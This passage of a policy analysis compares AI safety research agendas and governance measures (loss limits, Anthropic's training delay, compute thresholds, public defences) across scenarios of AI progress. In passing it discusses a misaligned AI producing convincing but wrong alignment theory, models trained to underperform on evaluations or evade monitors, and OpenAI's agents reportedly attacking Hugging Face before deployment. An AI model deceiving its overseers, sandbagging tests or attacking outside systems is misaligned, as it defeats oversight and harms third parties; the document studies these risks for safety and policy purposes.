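| AI control (getting safe work from untrusted AI) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Pretraining methods | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Training efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

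The five safety areas averaged 5.21 and the five capability areas 6.45. Much of the gap comes from differences in feedback, since an AI can easily check whether a program runs faster but not whether a theory of alignment is right. Safety research usually needs less compute, which is an advantage.

That advantage would grow if compute became scarce. Doubling the weight on the compute factor raises the safety average to 5.85 and lowers the capability average to 6.00, which nearly closes the gap. Slow growth caused by a shortage of chips or money may therefore be the best case for AI-assisted alignment research. The scores are too rough to rely on heavily, but the direction of the change makes sense.

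A commenter on the forecast gives another reason safety might do better than its scores suggest. Once AI can do tasks that take a week, developers will need at least a week to test directly whether a new version is better. Much alignment research may avoid that delay because it consists of shorter tasks. The forecast's author still considers poor feedback the main obstacle, and recommends that researchers turn more safety problems into ones with measurable results.

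Under a near plateau, AI would remain a useful assistant for programming and experiments, but people would have to supply most of the judgment. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill close to what alignment theory requires. If progress kept accelerating, that weakness might disappear, but researchers would have to rely on AI for work they were less and less able to check.

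Byrnes considers this plan "pretty doomed" in a new paradigm. Byrnes argues that an unaligned AI would have no reason to solve the problem properly, and that people are sometimes impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. Even an honest AI would come too late, because a brain-like AI able to do useful alignment research could more easily invent superintelligence. Byrnes does support using language models during the stall as tools to help people write code, organise the literature and test simple ideas.

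### Unfinished theory

Theoretical work on agents, often called agent foundations, uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and remain open to correction. This work doesn't depend on language models, but people could need decades to turn it into a working method, so it would seem worthless if powerful AI arrives in 2027.

Vladimir Nesov disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argues that AIs capable of doing research could continue even a hopelessly incomplete line of work that people had started, which would reduce reliance on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. How well they could continue it depends on how well people already understand it, so partial progress in the remaining years or months is useful even if AI arrives soon.

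The most serious reply is that people must be able to trust the AI's work. A misaligned AI could develop a half-finished theory into something convincing but wrong. How much trust is needed depends on the task. If the theory is precise enough for the AI to write a formal proof, people can use a computer to check each step instead of trusting the AI. But a proof checker can't establish whether the theorem describes the danger people care about. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for work that clarifies definitions and explains how to recognise a good answer. Another commenter similarly concludes that a framework for verifying results should come first.

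Theory also takes time away from work on existing systems and on policy. For that reason, a critic in the same discussion thinks short timelines cut the usefulness of long-term research by perhaps a factor of ten. Unfinished theory might also do harm if it steers AI researchers towards a mistaken idea. The same critic suspects that the argument for theory appeals to theorists because it justifies what they already do. The argument could still be right, but this suspicion is a reason to ask theorists which of their results an AI could use now.

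Someone would also have to choose to run the research. One participant doubts that AI companies would spend compute on ideas their leaders don't respect. Another replies that outside researchers could do the work with public models. The best public models are currently only slightly weaker than Anthropic's best internal one, but the gap could matter much more if progress accelerated and companies kept their best systems to themselves.

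Nesov's argument justifies some work on theory under continued acceleration, but probably not a large share of the total. The case for theory is stronger if progress stalls before a new paradigm arrives, because theorists would have years to work and other agendas might not carry over to the new paradigm. Under a near plateau, theorists would have even more time, but practical methods would do more than theory to reduce the harm from existing models.

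### The agendas in the four scenarios

The ratings below describe how useful further work on each agenda would be. "Evidence" means that tests or experience with existing models directly support the rating, though often weakly. "Argument" means that the rating rests mainly on reasoning about systems or conditions nobody has observed, so every rating for a new paradigm is labeled "Argument".

| Agenda | Near plateau | Slow growth | Stall then new paradigm | Continued acceleration |
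|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | High (evidence) | High, with repeated work (argument) | Useful during the stall, then low (argument) | Medium, because it often generalises poorly (evidence) |
| Interpretability | High (argument) | Medium to high (argument) | Medium, as some tools carry over (argument) | Medium if AI does much of the work (argument) |
| Reading visible reasoning | High (evidence) | Medium and falling (evidence) | Useful during the stall, then low (argument) | High at first, then falling fast (evidence) |
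| Evaluations | High (evidence) | High (evidence) | Medium, with repeated tests (argument) | High, but results expire quickly (evidence) |
| AI-assisted alignment research | Medium, because judgment is weak (evidence) | Medium to high if compute is scarce (argument) | Low to medium (argument) | High if people can check the work (argument) |
| Theory of agents | Low to medium (argument) | Medium (argument) | High (argument) | Low to medium, if AI takes it up (argument) |

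## Training limits, compute rules and public defences

Companies and governments can also reduce the danger from AI by slowing its development, by regulating the largest training runs or by making society harder to harm. Slowing development helps most if progress keeps accelerating and very little if it plateaus. Rules for the largest training runs stop working once smaller runs produce equally dangerous models. Public defences are useful in all four scenarios, but many of them take a year or more to put in place.

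### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's November 2026 post disclosing the losses of OpenAI's models also proposed "common limits" on training, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The agreement would specify a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and developers would set the next limit after reaching it.

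Pachocki chose loss because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. Developers can also measure loss no matter how much of the research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute for this purpose, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

If the first limit were 0.70, OpenAI's internal models would reach it in about two and a half months at the pace since early 2026. If pretraining stopped improving, they would never reach it, and the limit would have no effect. The limit also wouldn't restrain a new paradigm in which systems don't learn by predicting text.

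Kaplan replied in December that shared measures are a good idea, but that a limit on loss alone has three drawbacks. It ignores RL, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could easily get round it by changing training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model. The limit would also push them to rely more on RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

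The push towards RL seems the most serious of these. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL to produce the remaining progress. If so, a limit on loss alone might slow progress only a little and make models less trustworthy. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, because once developers had accepted it, they could add limits on later training.

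Outside auditors could deal with crude cheating, such as Larsen and colleagues' example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but might not be able to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or a real improvement.

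Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. The same loss limit for both companies would therefore stop Anthropic's models at a lower level of ability than OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, and measuring loss per byte would remove most of the remaining difference.

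Developers would also keep discovering better methods during a training limit. If methods improved threefold a year and nobody used the improvements in large runs, a one-year limit would end with a sudden fall of about 15% in reducible loss, roughly half a normal year's progress. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research on pretraining methods too. They argue that the sudden catch-up would make a limit harmful only if it did more damage than the extra time prevented.

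Kaplan would use three measures in addition to loss: a general score for the finished model, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two cover RL, but a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests too. That is a good reason to have outside auditors who work inside the companies and can check models that the public never sees. Kaplan also proposes this, as Faisal (2026) describes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

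### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has already postponed a training run without waiting for an agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining of its next model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

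The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2–3 days, or 5–7% of its length, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, so it can recover most of the lost time.

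A waiting period would do more. Under this rule, a company that finishes a new model must wait a set time before using it to build better models. Amodei proposes a wait of 60–90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
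|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates assume that the company waits every time it improves a model, so the delays add up. The rule also interrupts the feedback between better models and faster research. If AI contributed little to research, as it might under slow growth, the same wait would delay progress much less.

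The 2–3 day figure may still understate the value of the six-week delay. Anthropic can use the time to make the new model's weights harder to steal, which matters because nobody can undo a theft. The delay also gives other companies an example to follow or be judged against.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much slowing is enough. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Their disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which a six-week delay does not test.

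A voluntary slowdown also depends on what competitors do. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined it and could show that they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc slowdowns are a good first step but that pacing should be predictable and verifiable.

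One way to verify a slowdown is to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases towards the limit, so that companies gain little by relabelling their work. A compute limit would cover RL and experiments, which a limit on loss leaves out, but it would have little effect in a plateau that persists however much compute companies use.

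### Rules for the largest training runs

Some laws apply only to models that took a great deal of compute to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Regulators like these thresholds because very large training runs are rare, expensive and fairly easy to find. But a threshold works only as long as the most dangerous models also take the most compute to train.

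Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that compute will matter less over time because its returns diminish. They expect "meek" models, which have small training budgets, to approach the performance of the best models, even if the leading companies keep increasing their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

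With the Chinchilla exponent, the gap in loss between a large and a small developer is:

gap = k × (C_small^(−0.15) − C_large^(−0.15))

C is effective compute and k is a constant. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the gap must eventually close. In the table, two developers each start with a reducible loss of 1. Hardware and methods improve for both at Genewein and colleagues' rates, but only the leader raises its spending, by a factor of 2.5 each year.

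| Year | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the small developer's | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.500 | 0.328 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 98 | 0.315 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 0.099 | 0.024 | 0.075 |

The gap is widest between the third and fourth years. By the tenth year it has more than halved, although the leader by then spends 9,500 times as much.

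Whether the small developer has caught up depends on how loss translates into ability. Gundlach and colleagues argue that differences in loss reflect important differences in capability. But as a ratio, the small developer's reducible loss grows from 1.5 times the leader's in the third year to four times in the tenth. If ability depends on making ever fewer mistakes over long tasks, the leader could stay far ahead.

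The argument also assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of text prediction and has equally good methods. Secret methods, RL on new kinds of tasks and research done by a company's best models could all keep a leader ahead. The argument therefore fits a near plateau or slow growth better than continued acceleration.

Small developers are currently close behind the leaders in time but are not clearly catching up in ability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which include many of the leading open-weight models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 6–12 months ahead can do tasks 3 to 10 times as long, but with a seven-month doubling time, it can do tasks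 only about 2 to 3 times as long.

If progress accelerates, the gap in ability can therefore grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. If progress plateaus, followers would probably catch up within a year or so, unless they ran short of money or met an obstacle that the leaders had overcome. Gundlach and colleagues describe followers catching up, but nobody can yet tell whether diminishing returns to compute would be strong enough to make that happen while the leaders are still improving.

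Compute thresholds are also already becoming less effective because training methods are improving. By California's definition, most Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models, including some that 凤凰网 describes as advancing the frontier. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. Magic's fiftyfold saving would have the same effect almost at once.

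Legislators could lower the threshold, but then it would cover many harmless models and small developers. They could instead regulate by a model's tested abilities or a company's spending on AI. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, from the beginning of 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Any compute threshold could fail if Byrnes is right that a new paradigm could let one gaming graphics card train a human-level system.

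When small developers can match the leading companies, misuse becomes a larger worry than the conduct of those few companies. A government can inspect five laboratories, but not everyone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. If progress accelerates, the leading companies still need close attention, because their newest systems can do things no other system can.

### The time before a capability spreads

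For misuse, what cheap models can do matters more than how far they trail the best models. Even if the best models pull further ahead, small groups will eventually be able to do whatever the best models can do today. Helen Toner of CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from this point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long, so they should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period between when a leading model first shows the capability and when it becomes widely available.

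The length of the buffer depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and the ability becomes widespread once training costs $1 million. If better hardware and methods cut the cost 4.5-fold a year, the buffer lasts 4.6 years. An additional one-off fiftyfold saving would shorten it to two years. If methods stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, by a factor of 1.5 a year, the buffer would last 17 years.

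Those figures apply when people have to train their own model. Releasing an open-weight model with the same ability would end the buffer within months, and theft of the weights could end it overnight. Better security at AI companies therefore gives everyone else more time to prepare, which is useful even if dangerous capabilities eventually spread.

If AI progress nearly levelled off, few new buffers would begin, and governments could work through a fairly stable list of dangers. If progress kept accelerating, new dangers would appear before anyone had dealt with the old ones. Governments would also need to find out quickly that a buffer had begun, which depends on companies testing their newest models and sharing the results.

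### Defences outside the laboratories

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for such defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its main effects to take decades as organisations learn to use it. They recommend that policymakers focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, instead of restricting who has powerful AI.

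Their example of phishing shows why some defences can't be built into the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter has more information, such as the sender and the links, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

Many public defences would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Fixing software flaws protects against human hackers, and better outbreak detection and faster vaccine production help against natural diseases. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from AI. The best argument for these defences is that their value doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. They also don't lose public support if a predicted date for powerful AI passes without it arriving.

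How well liability works depends more on the scenario. If courts can make companies pay for the harm their models cause, companies have a reason to prevent it. In a plateau, harms would become familiar, so judges could work out who was responsible and insurers could set premiums. If progress accelerated, a new kind of harm might occur many times before the first judgment, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay. Open-weight models make liability harder to enforce in every scenario, because the person who misused the model may be impossible to find.

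Auditing and incident reporting help governments learn which dangers are real. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, and SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not have to report them, so this defence has the same weakness as other rules based on compute thresholds.

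Anthropic plans to go further voluntarily. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Dave Karpf doubts that this can work without legal backing. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banking supervisors, to whom Amodei compares such evaluators, have influence only because governments can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary audits permanently, but a weaker one to starting them while legislators draft a law.

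Narayanan and Kapoor note that some of their proposals for resilience, such as encouraging competition and open-weight releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Open models would help many defenders at little extra risk if AI progress levels off, but if it accelerates, they could spread a capability before anyone had prepared for it.

Slow adoption of AI would also give little protection against harm that starts inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, so public defences still had a role, but those defences could not have been built up gradually as AI spread through the economy.

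### How long each measure takes

The most serious objection to public defences is that AI may change faster than institutions can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The table compares several lead times with the growth in AI task lengths over the same period. The slower rate, a doubling every 14 months, could result from scarce compute.

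| Measure | Time taken | Growth in task length, doubling every 14 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic (September to November 2026) | About 2.5 months | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from published genome to authorisation (2020) | 11 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| California's SB 53, from bill to law in force (January 2025 to January 2026) | 12 months | 1.8-fold | 10-fold |
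| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models (April 2021 to August 2026) | 5 years 3 months | 23-fold | Over 100,000-fold |

The last figure is not a forecast, but it shows why a law that takes five years can't respond to particular systems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Even SB 53 followed a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, so the state needed almost two years from the first bill to a law in force.

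Voluntary commitments take effect much faster than laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. But a company can drop such a commitment just as quickly, whereas a law binds both the company and competitors that never volunteered.

Legislators can save time by passing broad powers in advance and letting an agency fill in the details. Amodei proposes this for the waiting period, which would start at 60–90 days and could be lengthened substantially by an agency. Stockpiling protective equipment, setting up DNA screening and building teams to fix software flaws also don't require knowing which model will come next. This work can start now, but new legal duties or institutions will probably arrive too late if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027.

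A slowdown could allow more time for defences that are slow to put in place. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that AI companies might have to slow development so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the limits now under discussion would gain little time. Lifland estimates that even a 60–90-day waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. By comparison, SB 53 took about a year to become law and come into force.
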